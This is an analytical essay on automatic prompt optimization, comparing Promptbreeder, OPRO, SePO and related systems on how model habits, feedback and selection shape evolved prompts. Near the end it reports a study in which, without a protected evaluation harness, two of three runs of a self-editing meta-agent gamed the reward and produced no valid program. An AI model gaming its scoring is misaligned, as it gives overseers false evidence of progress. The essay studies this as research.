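Promptbreeder's runs are short, so the number of rewrites a tendency needs matters. Paraphrasing cycles appear within 15 steps and toxicity falls quickly, so a run is long enough for tendencies like these to affect the prompts. Slower ones, like those in most of the program chains, would have only a partial effect.

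If a trait affects the score, its long-run frequency in the chain estimates the prior in the earlier formula, and so can show how much resistance selection has to overcome. A count of distinct texts can't estimate that prior, because a chain may visit 50 programs and spend nearly all its time on two of them.

But a neutral chain can't show whether selection will succeed. It replaces every text with its rewrite, while Promptbreeder keeps the winner of each tournament unchanged and mutates only a copy. Suppose a mutator adds a useful phrase to 1% of the prompts that lack it and deletes it from half of those that have it. In a neutral chain, the phrase would appear about 2% of the time. If prompts with the phrase always beat prompts without it, and ties were broken at random, Promptbreeder's tournaments would lead to a large population in which about 67% of prompts had the phrase.

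Gurkan and colleagues suggest that selection may help push a model beyond its attractors, but they leave open how the two interact. They also advise people who build such systems to run neutral chains first, to find instructions that keep producing new forms. This is an easy precaution, but new forms are not necessarily better. The classical operator, for example, reached its 143 structures by inserting random code.

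## How much do the model's own habits matter once a score selects?

In a neutral chain, the model's habits alone determine where the text goes. An optimizer adds a score, but the score can only choose among prompts that a model has written, so those habits still limit the choice. If a useful idea turns up in a fraction p of the model's rewrites, the chance that it appears at least once in K rewrites is

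1 − (1 − p)^K

A Promptbreeder run of 25 generations produces 625 mutated copies. An idea that the mutator writes once in 100 rewrites will almost certainly appear. The chance falls to 46% for an idea it writes once in 1,000 rewrites, and to 6% for one it writes once in 10,000, no matter how well the idea would score.

Feedback can raise p. A model that sees which questions were answered incorrectly may write the missing instruction in one rewrite out of 20, even if it would almost never write it from the old prompt alone. How much the prior matters in a working optimizer therefore depends on whether the rewriting model uses the errors and scores it receives. Early evidence suggested that it made little use of them.

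### Rewording and reflection

*Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of rewriting a prompt. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and two weaker models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat, used them to answer the questions. The four tasks came from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models: counting objects, checking whether directions lead back to the start, spotting sarcasm, and choosing the question that fits an answer.

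Existing optimizers differed in their starting prompts and search procedures as well as in how they rewrote prompts, so Ma and colleagues gave all five methods the same starting prompts and search procedure. Each search began with ten prompts that a model had written from a human instruction and some examples. In each of ten steps, GPT-4 wrote two new versions of every surviving prompt, and the program kept the best five.

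One method, based on APE, only asked GPT-4 to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. Three others used reflection, in which GPT-4 saw questions that the target model had got wrong, explained the errors and revised the prompt. OPRO's method showed GPT-4 earlier prompts with their scores.

Rewording matched reflection on many of the tasks and generally beat OPRO's method. Two elaborate forms of reflection did no better than the basic one. GPT-4 had no information about the errors when it reworded prompts, so selection among its variants apparently accounted for most of the improvement.

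The starting prompts already drew on task examples, though, so rewording started from a good base. Ma and colleagues also plotted the highest test score that any prompt had reached so far, in the best of three runs. Taking the maximum inflates the score through the winner's curse and can also hide a real difference between typical prompts.

### Errors that never happened

Ma and colleagues then replaced the real errors with made-up ones and left the rest of the search unchanged. They flipped the target model's answers and drew the errors from the altered set. On a yes-or-no task, this makes questions the model got right look like mistakes. An optimizer that works by diagnosing errors should do much worse with these made-up ones.

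With Llama-2 as the target, it did about as well on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on object counting, though the best scores there were still close.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4 sort the feedback on object counting into groups. The groups were largely the same for Llama-2's real errors, its made-up errors and GPT-3.5-Turbo's real errors. One common group said the model might not count "a" or "an" as one. This accounted for 20% of the feedback on Llama-2's real errors, 12% on its made-up errors and 22.7% on GPT-3.5-Turbo's real errors. GPT-4 gave this feedback even when the prompt already had clear guidance on how to count "a" and "an". Real errors may have had some influence, since the share was lower for made-up ones, but most of the feedback seems to have come from GPT-4's expectations about counting tasks.

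The feedback was also repetitive. From the second step on, more than half of the new comments on a prompt matched a comment from earlier in that prompt's history. Some of this repetition may be legitimate, since a fault that a revision fails to fix still warrants a comment.

Made-up errors still contain real questions, from which a model can learn what the task involves. The experiment removed only the information about where the target model fails.

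Other results from the same work favor reflection. Ma and colleagues took the prompts from the first or second step of reflection and only reworded them after that. On most tasks, the best of these prompts beat those produced by rewording from the start and those produced by reflection throughout. So an early round of reflection added something useful, but later rounds often failed to find a wording that worked on the target.

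The target models were part of the problem, because a good instruction can't improve the score if the target doesn't follow it. When GPT-4 added a simple instruction to the prompts, such as including the word "Alright" in the response, Llama-2 followed it less than half of the time in most steps, and GPT-3.5-Turbo less than 30% of the time.

Ma and colleagues got much larger gains by changing how GPT-4 responded to an error. It wrote step-by-step prompts with a demonstration, identified the step where the target model had failed, and broke that step into smaller ones. On object counting, Llama-2's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 86.0% in one round, while the best prompt from the earlier methods had reached 45.5%. The starting prompts already included demonstrations, so those don't explain the rise. The researchers didn't repeat this test with made-up errors, but GPT-4 probably couldn't have found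 the failed step from a general idea of the task.

### Scores and errors in OPRO and Promptbreeder

OPRO's designers had noticed a similar weakness. When they showed the optimizing model questions that the current instructions got wrong, instead of randomly chosen ones, the results were about the same. Promptbreeder's early trials suggest the same weakness, since the model did not understand the fitness values and copied list entries instead. But Fernando and colleagues note that another group had reported the opposite about numerical scores, and they leave the question open.

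Scores did help in OPRO, where hiding them made the search less effective even though the instructions were still listed from worst to best. The setup may explain the difference from Promptbreeder. OPRO's meta-prompt explained what the scores meant, while Promptbreeder's mutator had no instruction tuning and only continued the text it received, and copying an entry is a natural way to continue a list.

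The record of earlier attempts also changed what OPRO's model wrote. When the model wrote 50 instructions for GSM8K at once without that record, none beat the starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8% on test questions. When it had the record and wrote eight new instructions per step, it found "Let's do the math!" by the fifth step, after about 40 instructions, and that instruction scored 76.3%. The model could evidently write the better instruction, but it needed the record to make that instruction likely enough to appear.

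### Wrong answer keys

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* reports a similar test with a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered questions, then rewrote its prompt after seeing its answers next to the correct ones. In some runs the researchers showed it wrong answers instead of the correct ones, and in others they showed it neither. The tasks were expert-level science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and puzzles about who is lying.

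Wrong answers did not significantly lower accuracy on any task. Missing answers did, but only on the lying puzzles. The researchers suggest that rewriting mostly improves the answer format and general working habits, such as reasoning in steps or not giving up too soon, which a model can learn even from a wrong answer key.

Some of the gain required no feedback. Asking Claude to improve the prompt, without showing it any questions or answers, raised accuracy on science and arithmetic. Asking it only to rephrase the prompt had no measurable effect. Revising the prompt with feedback gave higher accuracy than either method on arithmetic and the lying puzzles, so the model's general prompt-writing habits helped but did not produce the whole gain.

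Most of this evidence comes from runs that accepted every rewrite, with 30 runs per condition. The researchers did only five runs per condition in which a rewrite had to score better to be accepted, so each comparison of these runs had about a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect. The finding about wrong answers is therefore weakly supported for loops that select rewrites by score. In one exploratory comparison of these runs, however, also using wrong answers for scoring lowered accuracy on arithmetic.

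One of the best prompts for the lying puzzles came from a mistake. The model had to say whether each of three people was telling the truth, and "unknown" was occasionally the right answer. In one batch it answered "unknown" every time. A second model's critique wrongly stated that a puzzle with an undecidable character had a definite solution, and the rewriting step turned this into a rule that such puzzles always have definite answers. The rule is false, but it raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often. When the feedback was based on the correct answers, the prompts typically contained milder, more accurate advice, and the model often still gave up early.

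The researchers also varied the number of candidates in this setup. Writing five variants per step and keeping the best clearly beat accepting every rewrite, but testing a single variant before accepting it did not. Scoring seems to have helped mainly by picking out the best of several variants, and less by blocking bad rewrites.

### Faults that a model could hardly guess

The prompts SePO evolved in 2026 contain details that are hard to explain by the model's habits. SePO's rewriting model reads a batch of 16 examples, about half of them failures. For MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, one evolved prompt forbids Python's built-in max and min functions and asks for explicit comparisons instead. The prompt's stated reason is that the tests share one set of names, and some reuse "max" or "min" for something else, which makes later calls to the function crash. The same prompt warns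 that the expected output ('Some String') is plain text in Python, because a one-item tuple needs a comma.

The Sudoku prompt addresses a different fault. Each puzzle is a string of 16 digits with zeros for empty cells, and the prompt explains that models tend to drop characters from runs such as "0000". It requires the model to split the string into four rows, rejoin them and compare the result with the original before solving the puzzle.

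Tao and colleagues say these rules target failures specific to each task. A general habit of writing careful instructions would not produce a ban on max and min. MBPP has been public since 2021, so the rewriting model could have seen its quirks in training, but that alone would not explain why it brought them up. Accuracy rose from 91.20% to 96.20% on MBPP and from 96.95% to 99.90% on Sudoku. Tao and colleagues did not remove the rules one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

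The model's habits are easier to see in the form of the prompts. The evolved prompts for olympiad mathematics, science and programming all have numbered rules with bold headings, warnings in capital letters and demands for exhaustive reasoning. The program gave no points for this formatting. The Sudoku prompt's explanation that tokenizers lose repeated characters also draws on general knowledge about language models. The failures showed that something was wrong, and the model supplied a likely cause.

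### Changing the rewriting model

Changing only the model that writes the prompts is a cleaner way to measure the prior. The OPRO paper does this on GSM8K, with PaLM 2-L answering the questions throughout.

| Rewriting model | Test accuracy | Best instruction |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, instruction-tuned | 80.2% | "Take a deep breath and work on this problem…" |
| PaLM 2-L | 79.9% | "Break this down." |
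| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.5% | "A little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach…" |
| GPT-4 | 74.5% | "Let's combine our numerical command and clear thinking…" |

All four instructions scored far above the 34.0% that PaLM 2-L reached with no instruction, and their scores differ by at most 5.7 points. Their wording varies much more. On a movie-recommendation task, PaLM 2-L produced "The best film:", which scored 88.4%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a 37-word sentence containing the phrase "an exceptional cinematic experience", which scored 88.0%. Because those scores are so close, the choice between the two wordings depended almost entirely on the rewriting model.

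The accuracy differences are less certain. The table lists the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each rewriting model, which inflates every model's score, and the untuned PaLM 2-L needed a differently formatted meta-prompt. GPT-4 came last, so a stronger rewriting model doesn't necessarily find better prompts. In later experiments, Yang and Shi saw no clear gain from a larger rewriting model, but Singhal and colleagues improved results by 11.5% when they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

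SePO's model swap doesn't show how much the rewriting model's habits matter, because Tao and colleagues replaced both the rewriting model and the answering model, using Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. The average gain over the hand-written prompts fell from 4.49 to 2.13 points, and either change could be responsible. The gain on MBPP fell only from 5.00 to 4.55 points. This would be expected if much of that gain came from faults in the tests, which affect any model, but Tao and colleagues don't report whether the new prompts contain the same rules.

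Rewriting models also favor certain kinds of edits. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyzes successive prompt revisions from several optimizers and finds that the edits associated with gains differ between groups of tasks. A model that favors the same edits everywhere will therefore help on some tasks and do harm on others. One remedy is to take the choice of strategy away from the model. *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (2025) adds explicit selection of prompt-writing strategies to EvoPrompt, which improved its performance on hard reasoning tasks. The best version used Thompson sampling, which picks strategies at random but favors those that have worked so far, and the model still wrote every prompt.

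### Moving prompts to other models

An optimized prompt should help other models about as much as the one it evolved on if it consists of general advice, but it should lose most of its benefit on other models if it corrects one model's errors. Selection by score can fit a prompt to a model's errors even when the rewriting model never sees them, so transfer tests measure the combined influence of scores and feedback from the target model.

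The benefit of an optimized prompt carries over to other models to varying degrees. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that prompts optimized for one model lowered another model's accuracy by 1.4% on average, on 400 hard questions about whether one statement follows from another. About 90% of the answers stayed the same. More of the benefit carried over in *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), which optimized prompts for a wide range of creative responses. Prompts found with two other models gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B 64% to 67% of the diversity gain it got from its own prompts. Roughly a third of the gain thus depended on searching with Qwen3-1.7B itself, though the experiment used one dataset and one search per source model.

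A model does not always do best with prompts it wrote itself, though some researchers expect it to. *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* (2025) includes baselines in which each answering model optimizes its own prompts because of that expectation. *PMPO* (2025) reports that prompts consistently work best on the model that produced them, but its figures are less consistent. On a navigation task, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.800 with its own prompt and 0.860 with one from the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-14B did best with its own prompt, but only by 0.004. However, small models often did worse with prompts from large ones, perhaps because they struggle with long or complex instructions.

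*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, used a single model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to write prompts for eight other models that solved chess puzzles, and tested six optimization algorithms. The best prompts from the same algorithm had a similar make-up whichever model they were written for. GEPA's combined long chess instructions with formatting rules and an assigned role, while those from SIMBA, which compares successful and failed attempts, were mainly chess advice and examples. The categories used to describe the prompts are broad, so prompts with similar proportions could still give different advice.

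Lesort and colleagues then gave each model the others' prompts. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a system that only chooses among legal moves, improved all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%, more than any algorithm achieved by optimizing for DeepSeek directly. The prompt must therefore contain advice that helps many models besides the one whose scores selected it.

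Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompts, 7.57 points, but its best prompt made five of the seven other models worse. Examples made up about 78% of the text in its prompts. Two algorithms that leave the instructions unchanged and add only examples the target has already solved raised Flash Lite's accuracy by 6.1 and 6.9 points, compared with 0.7 for GEPA. Most of this model's gain therefore came from its own correct work, which the program selected by score, and very little depended on how Gemini 3.5 Flash tends to write instructions.

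## What are the mutation prompts themselves selected for?

A rewriting model's habits appear in its output partly because of the instruction it follows, and in Promptbreeder that instruction also evolves. If selection made mutation prompts better at improving task prompts, the loop could gradually overcome some of those habits. But Promptbreeder scores only the task prompts, so a mutation prompt spreads when the task prompts in its unit outscore those in a competing unit.

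### How a useful mutation prompt gets lost

Suppose unit 1 has task prompts that score 70% and a mutation prompt that adds 3 points, on average, each time the mutator uses it. Unit 2's task prompts score 80%, and its mutation prompt adds nothing. If each unit answers its own batch of 100 questions, the measured difference between them has a standard error of

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20)/100) ≈ 0.061

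The real gap of 10 points is about 1.64 times as large, so unit 2 wins about 95% of their comparisons. The program then overwrites unit 1, including its useful mutation prompt, with a mutated copy of unit 2.

Unit 1's descendants would need to use the mutation prompt four times to overtake unit 2. Each use requires a win, and many wins wouldn't lead to a use. Hyper-mutation replaces the inherited mutation prompt before using it, so only two of the eight operators that write new text apply it unchanged. If the program picks evenly among the eight, a mutation prompt that adds 3 points per use adds an average of 0.75 points per copy. With that advantage, a copy would beat an otherwise equal rival that scores 80% only about 55% of the time.

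The same problem affects a whole population. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for the task prompts' true accuracies, 3 points for the mutation prompts' effects, and 4 points for the error from measuring on 100 questions. The variance of a newly rewritten unit's score is then 100 + 9 + 16 = 125, and the mutation prompts account for 9 of that, or about 7%.

Useless mutation prompts can spread for the same reason. If a unit and all its descendants kept winning, they would number 16 after four generations. About nine would still have the original mutation prompt, and hyper-mutation would have changed the prompt in the others. The original could spread this way without improving a single task prompt. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, when a gene variant with no benefit of its own becomes common because it sits close to a beneficial one.

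### The most successful mutation prompts

Fernando and colleagues report which mutation prompts did best in a run on GSM8K. Each score is the share of uses that led to a better task prompt. The last column compares each mutation prompt with the designers' handwritten text.

| Mutation prompt | Score | Closest handwritten text |
|---|---|---|
| "Please summarise and improve the following instruction" | 24.13% | The hyper-mutation prompt, spelled differently |
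| "Simplify this instruction by breaking it up into separate sentences…" | 17.8% | None |
| "As a really good teacher, explain the instruction…" | 16.2% | Seed mutation prompt 8, with one word changed |
| "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child" | 10.0% | Seeds 7 and 8, in part |
| "100 hints" | 4.3% | The zero-order operator's template, shortened |
| "A list of 100 hints" | 3.4% | The zero-order operator's template |

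Four of the six mutation prompts that the paper presents as evolved are almost exactly what the designers wrote. The best one is the instruction that was supposed to stay fixed at the top of the system. The mutator may have copied it into the population, since a model without instruction tuning often repeats part of its input. Or the count may have included the operators' fixed templates along with the units' own mutation prompts. In either case, the list is weak evidence that evolution produced better rewriting instructions than people had.

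The scores are also uncertain, because Fernando and colleagues don't report how many uses each one is based on. A score of 24.13% would fit 7 successes in 29 uses, for example, which has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 42%. Picking the most successful prompts from a run also tends to overstate their true success rates, an effect known as the winner's curse.

### Fresh mutation prompts did better than inherited ones

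A second table gives the share of copies that scored higher than their parent, for each type of operator on GSM8K.

| Operator | Copies that beat their parent |
|---|---|
| Zero-order hyper-mutation | 42% |
| Lineage-based mutation | 26% |
| First-order hyper-mutation | 23% |
| Rank-and-index | 12.7% |
| Direct mutation | 12% |
| Estimation of distribution | 10.7% |
| Lamarckian mutation | 6.3% |

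Zero-order hyper-mutation, which rewrites the task prompt with a fresh mutation prompt, succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 12% for direct mutation, which includes rewriting with the inherited mutation prompt. If selection had been improving the mutation prompts, the inherited ones should have done better than random new ones.

The direct-mutation figure probably also includes zero-order prompt generation, which doesn't use the mutation prompt. But even if that operator made up half of the cases and never succeeded, the inherited mutation prompts would have succeeded only 24% of the time. However, the mutator writes fresh mutation prompts from the problem description, so they can restore task information that a prompt has lost. The 42% may therefore be a poor measure of how good the fresh mutation prompts were at rewriting.

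The table also doesn't show how often an unchanged copy would beat its parent by luck. If the program scored both on new questions, the copy would win about 46% of the time, with ties accounting for the shortfall from 50%. If the parent kept the score that won its tournament, the copy would win only about 30% of the time, because that score is already the higher of two. The 42% for zero-order hyper-mutation falls between these figures, so it could arise without any real improvement. All the other operators fall below 30%, which suggests that their rewrites usually did harm. Rescoring some unchanged copies would have given the right baseline.

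The success rates in the table don't measure how important each operator is, though Fernando and colleagues conclude from them that all the operators are important. An operator that rarely succeeds can still supply the one change a run needs. The Lamarckian operator has the lowest success rate, yet removing it hurt performance most in the ETHOS test with the uninformative description.

### What happened without hyper-mutation

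An ablation, in which researchers remove one component and rerun the system, is a better test of importance. Fernando and colleagues used populations of 10 units and 200 evaluations, equivalent to 20 generations, and replaced each hyper-mutation step with ordinary prompt generation. The table shows how the population's mean training score, averaged over the whole run, differed from the full system's on eight datasets.

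| Component removed | Average difference, in points | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Varied starting task prompts | −8.7 | −13.7 to −2.4 |
| Lamarckian operator | −3.6 | −8.1 to −0.3 |
| Hyper-mutation | −3.3 | −16.4 to +1.8 |
| Random choice of starting mutation prompts | −1.5 | −12.1 to +4.8 |

Removing hyper-mutation lowered the score on seven of the eight datasets. Most of the average loss comes from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need multi-step reasoning, where the score fell by 16.4 points. The average loss on the other seven was 1.5 points. The appendix gives one number per dataset and no measure of how much repeated runs vary, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

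The GSM8K result in the last row fits the list of successful mutation prompts. The mean score was 4.8 points higher when every unit started with the plain handwritten instruction "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:" than when units started with random seeds from the varied list.

It is harder to tell why hyper-mutation helped. Each use immediately applies a new mutation prompt to rewrite the task prompt, and also leaves that mutation prompt in the unit for later generations to inherit. The ablation removes both effects, so it can't separate them. A run of this size makes about 100 copies, of which about 25 would undergo hyper-mutation, so selection had little time to act on the inherited mutation prompts. One could separate the effects by using each new mutation prompt once and then restoring the old one. If the score didn't drop, inheritance wasn't needed.

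Mutation prompts have little chance to improve step by step, even in a full-size run. A task prompt's lineage goes through about 12 rounds of mutation, so its mutation prompt would change about three times. On average, half of those would be zero-order changes, which start again from the problem description.

A baseline in the 2024 version also limits how much of Promptbreeder's accuracy can be attributed to evolved mutation prompts. Fernando and colleagues generated 2,000 task prompts with the starting procedure alone, without evolution. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the resulting accuracy was within 4.3 points of full Promptbreeder's. On the eighth, GSM8K, the gap was 18.4 points, so some kind of evolution mattered a great deal there.

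### Second-order selection

Selection on how variants arise, acting through the success of those variants, has a longer history in optimization with numbers. In an evolution strategy, a method that German engineers began developing in the 1960s, each candidate solution x can carry its own step size σ, which sets how far its offspring tend to land from it:

σ′ = σ × exp(τ × z₁)

x′ = x + σ′ × z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and τ is a constant that sets how quickly the step size changes. The program scores only x′. A good step size spreads because it tends to produce good solutions and stays attached to them. Hyper-mutation works in the same order, changing the mutation prompt before using it.

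This kind of selection may not find the best way to mutate. Clune, Misevic and colleagues tested this in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (2008), using Avida, a virtual world where small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. They first ran populations of 3,600 programs for about 15,000 generations at each of 15 fixed mutation rates. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per program per generation.

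When the mutation rate was allowed to evolve, it ended far below the best fixed rate, whether it started above or below it. Populations that started with a high rate passed through the best rate on the way down. Final fitness, on a log10 scale, averaged 14.45 at the best fixed rate, 4.61 when an evolving rate started high, and 1.23 when it started low.

Most mutations do immediate harm, while the benefits of the rare good ones come later. Clune and colleagues showed this by letting two kinds of program compete that differed only in mutation rate. One had the best long-term rate, and the other never mutated. The kind that never mutated drove the other extinct within 40 generations in all 50 trials, although it could no longer adapt.

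In a simplified version of the problem where every step toward a better solution was itself an improvement, mutation rates evolved close to the best value. When improvement required crossing a wide "valley" of worse solutions, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell. Clune and colleagues then tested a faster-mutating group against a rival with a quarter of its mutation rate. The faster group took over in 149 of 250 trials when it had to wait for a member to cross the valley, and in 242 when a single member started on the far side.

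Prompts probably resemble the harder case, because small changes in wording can cause large drops in score. In OPRO's tests, "Let's think step by step." scored 13 points higher than a near-synonym.

### Cautious and bold mutation prompts

The argument also applies to tournaments between prompts. Suppose 50 units all score 80%, and every mutation uses the unit's own mutation prompt. Half the units have a cautious mutation prompt, which produces copies that always score the same as their parents. The other half have a bold one, which nearly always lowers the score by 10 points but occasionally raises it by 10.

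The bold group shrinks quickly, because a copy at 70% loses about 95% of its meetings with units at 80%. Before the group dies out, its 80% members make about 30 copies. If one bold rewrite in 10 succeeds, there is a 96% chance that at least one of those copies reaches 90%. The chance falls to 26% if one in 100 succeeds, and to 3% if one in 1,000 does. A copy that reaches 90% wins most of its tournaments and spreads the bold mutation prompt. Selection therefore keeps a bold mutation prompt only if it produces an improvement soon, even when no other prompt in the population can produce one.

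The same pressure applies to the mutator's evolving temperature. A lower temperature makes rewrites less varied, so copies of a winner are more likely to stay as good as the winner. Fernando and colleagues list the evolving temperature among their methods for helping a stuck population escape, but if it behaves like Avida's mutation rate, selection would lower it and make it less effective at this. The effect would be hard to see in one run because random steps of up to 0.2 move a lineage's temperature by about 0.4 over 12 copies even without selection.

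Other biological models suggest exceptions. *Variable Mutation Rates as an Adaptive Strategy in Replicator Populations* describes the theory that selection lowers mutation rates in a constant environment, but poorly adapted populations can benefit from higher ones. Early in a run, when most prompts are bad, bold rewriting does less harm. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* reports that in Earl and Deem's simulations of protein evolution, selection favored larger changes when the environment shifted faster or further. Promptbreeder draws new questions for each evaluation, but the task stays the same, so this second exception shouldn't apply.

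Shortsighted selection may also do less harm in a short run. In Avida, the lowest mutation rate gave the highest fitness for the first 50 generations, and the best long-term rate pulled ahead only after about 230. Generations in the two systems aren't comparable, but a Promptbreeder run of 20 to 30 generations may end before cautious mutation prompts become a disadvantage.

Recombination makes second-order selection weaker still. As Clune and colleagues point out, sex separates genes that raise the mutation rate from the good mutations they cause, so the genes benefit less from those mutations. Promptbreeder's crossover can do the same by moving a successful task prompt into another unit without the mutation prompt that produced it. The receiving unit's mutation prompt then benefits instead.

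Evolving the way a system mutates can still be useful. Coward et al. (2024), in *Higher Order and Self-Referential Evolution for Population-Based Methods*, studied population-based training, which trains many models at once and copies the settings of the better ones with small changes. They let the parameter at the top of the mutation hierarchy mutate itself. This made the results less sensitive to badly chosen starting settings, which is a smaller benefit than finding the best way to search.

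### Scoring the rewriter by the improvement it causes

SePO avoids the credit problem by scoring the rewriting model's own prompt, which plays the part of Promptbreeder's mutation prompt. Tao and colleagues measure the change in accuracy it causes:

score = accuracy of the new task prompt − accuracy of the old task prompt

In the earlier example, the mutation prompt in unit 1 would get +3 and the one in unit 2 would get 0, even though unit 2 had the better task prompts. Tao and colleagues also define a relative version, which divides the gain by the remaining error. By that measure, an improvement from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 50% to 75%.

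Measuring a change in score is noisier than measuring a single score. If every measurement used a separate batch of 100 questions, the useful mutation prompt would score higher than the other only 64% of the time after one use of each. Raising that to 95% would take 22 uses of each. SePO reduces the noise by testing the old and new task prompts on the same examples. But it runs only five generations of two candidates each, and a candidate enters the archive if it scores at least as high as its parent, with no margin for error.

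The finished rewriter then optimizes a task prompt for each of five tasks. Tao and colleagues compared the standard system, which evolves the rewriter on a mixture of four tasks, with two variants. One kept the handwritten rewriter prompt, and the other evolved the rewriter on the target task alone.

| Task | Handwritten rewriter prompt | Evolved on the target task | Evolved on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
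| AIME'25 (olympiad mathematics) | 62.81 | 60.94 | 64.22 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 39.76 | 37.46 | 43.39 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 76.21 | 76.72 | 78.18 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 95.95 | 95.55 | 96.20 |
| Sudoku | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.90 |
| Average | 74.94 | 74.09 | 76.38 |

Evolving the rewriter on a mixture added 1.44 points on average, about a third of SePO's total gain of 4.49 points over the handwritten task prompts. Half of the 1.44 points came from ARC-AGI-1. The other two thirds of the total gain came from optimizing the task prompts with a handwritten rewriter prompt.

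Evolving the rewriter prompt on the target task gave a lower average score than not evolving it. A rewriter prompt evolved on only one task may accumulate advice that fits its training examples and little else. The same could happen in Promptbreeder, which starts each run with new mutation prompts and tests them on a single task. It also scores them less directly than SePO does.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single-task version. Tao and colleagues chose the size of the mixture by its results on training examples for AIME'25 and ARC-AGI-1, the two tasks where the mixture beats the single-task version by the most. They average over five runs but don't report how much the runs differ.

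They also argue that the rewriter learns a general skill, since it beats the handwritten task prompts even on tasks unlike those it evolved on. But the relevant comparison is with the handwritten rewriter prompt. Leaving related tasks out of the mixture lowered the evolved rewriter's scores by 1.30 points on AIME'25, 4.95 on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.66 on GPQA. Subtracting these losses from the main results gives about 62.9, 38.4 and 76.5, against 62.8, 39.8 and 76.2 for the handwritten rewriter prompt. The handwritten rewriter prompt also did just as well on Sudoku, which was never in the mixture. So the evolved rewriter seems to do better mainly on tasks related to those it evolved on.

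One evolved rewriter prompt shows that this selection favored caution. The handwritten original told the model to analyze successes and failures, propose edits and choose the best. The evolved prompt tells it to look first for regressions, which are questions that the old task prompt got right and the new one got wrong. It also forbids shortening the answering model's reasoning or inventing rules that fit particular test cases, and it asks for "targeted additions rather than sweeping structural overhauls". Tao and colleagues attribute this caution to the archive's admission rule, which rejects any candidate that scores below its parent.

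That resembles what happened in Avida, where selection also favored fewer harmful changes. But SePO's rewriter can avoid harm by diagnosing it, while an organism in Avida can only mutate less. The rewriting model's habits probably contributed too, since warnings against overfitting are standard advice in machine learning.

### Systems that edit their own search procedure

Several later systems let a model revise more of the search than a single instruction. AlphaEvolve, for example, has a model write additional instructions for its own prompts and evolves them alongside the programs. In a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the results were worse without these evolved instructions.

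Larger effects have come from systems that work on language tasks. *MetaSkill-Evolve (2026)* has a fast loop that improves an agent's skills and a slow loop that improves the procedure for improving them. Freezing the slow loop lowered test accuracy from 55.32% to 48.94% on OfficeQA and from 45.26% to 37.21% on SealQA, two question-answering benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, accuracy fell from 94.23% to 92.31%. The ALFWorld figures match 49 and 48 successes out of 52, so that drop may be a single task.

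*One Prompt Does Not Fit All* adapts information extraction to different users. Removing its outer loop, which revises the editing instructions, lowered the main score from 74.6 to 57.6, the largest drop from removing any component. The outer loop also needed variety. Increasing the simulated users from 50 to 150 raised the score by 15.7 points, and the score leveled off after 200. Similarly, in SePO, evolving the rewriter helped only when it was trained on several tasks.

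*Where Autonomy Belongs (2026)* reports smaller effects in a system that adapts its search policy as it evolves programs. On a signal-processing problem, keeping the default policy throughout reduced performance by 5.5%, and removing the system's higher-level guidance reduced it by 3.9%. On packing 26 circles into a fixed area, the losses were only 0.3% and 1%. According to the paper, a better search procedure helps more with signal processing because the program has to work on a whole family of signals, while the packing problem has one fixed target.

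These ablations show that revising the search procedure can help, but they don't show that second-order selection is responsible. In *One Prompt Does Not Fit All*, much of the improvement can come from transmission, in which the model reviews its successful edits and writes new instructions, while selection among competing versions may add little. Promptbreeder's mutator has no record of past edits to review, so its mutation prompts can improve only by chance and selection, or through what the model already knows about writing instructions.

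A model that edits the search procedure may also find ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In *Harnessing Agentic Evolution (2026)*, a "meta-agent" revises the procedure that generates candidate programs. The task was to make a piece of low-level code run in as few processor cycles as possible. The full system reached 1,138 cycles without exploiting the scoring. Without the protected harness that separates evaluation from the search, one of three runs reached 1,167 cycles, but the other two gamed the reward and produced no valid result. Promptbreeder's mutation prompts can't game the score in this way, because they can change only the text of task prompts and the program does the grading.

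## Does the loop seek diversity for its own sake?

A Promptbreeder population can lose variety quickly. If one unit's descendants won every tournament against outsiders, they would make up about 92% of a population of 50 after seven generations and over 99% after eight. Mutation would still change the wording of each copy, but all the prompts might be versions of one idea. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) calls this premature convergence, in which a population collapses to the same or very similar solutions before the search has properly explored alternatives.

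Designers usually preserve diversity because a mediocre prompt may lead to a better one later, so diversity is a means to a higher score. But a search can also select for diversity directly, keeping a solution because it differs from the others, however badly it does the task. In that case, diversity is part of what the loop optimizes.

### Searches that reward novelty or coverage

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe novelty search, which ignores the objective when it selects. It scores each candidate by how far its behavior is from that of its k nearest neighbors, counting both the current population and an archive of earlier novelties:

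novelty(x) = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbors)

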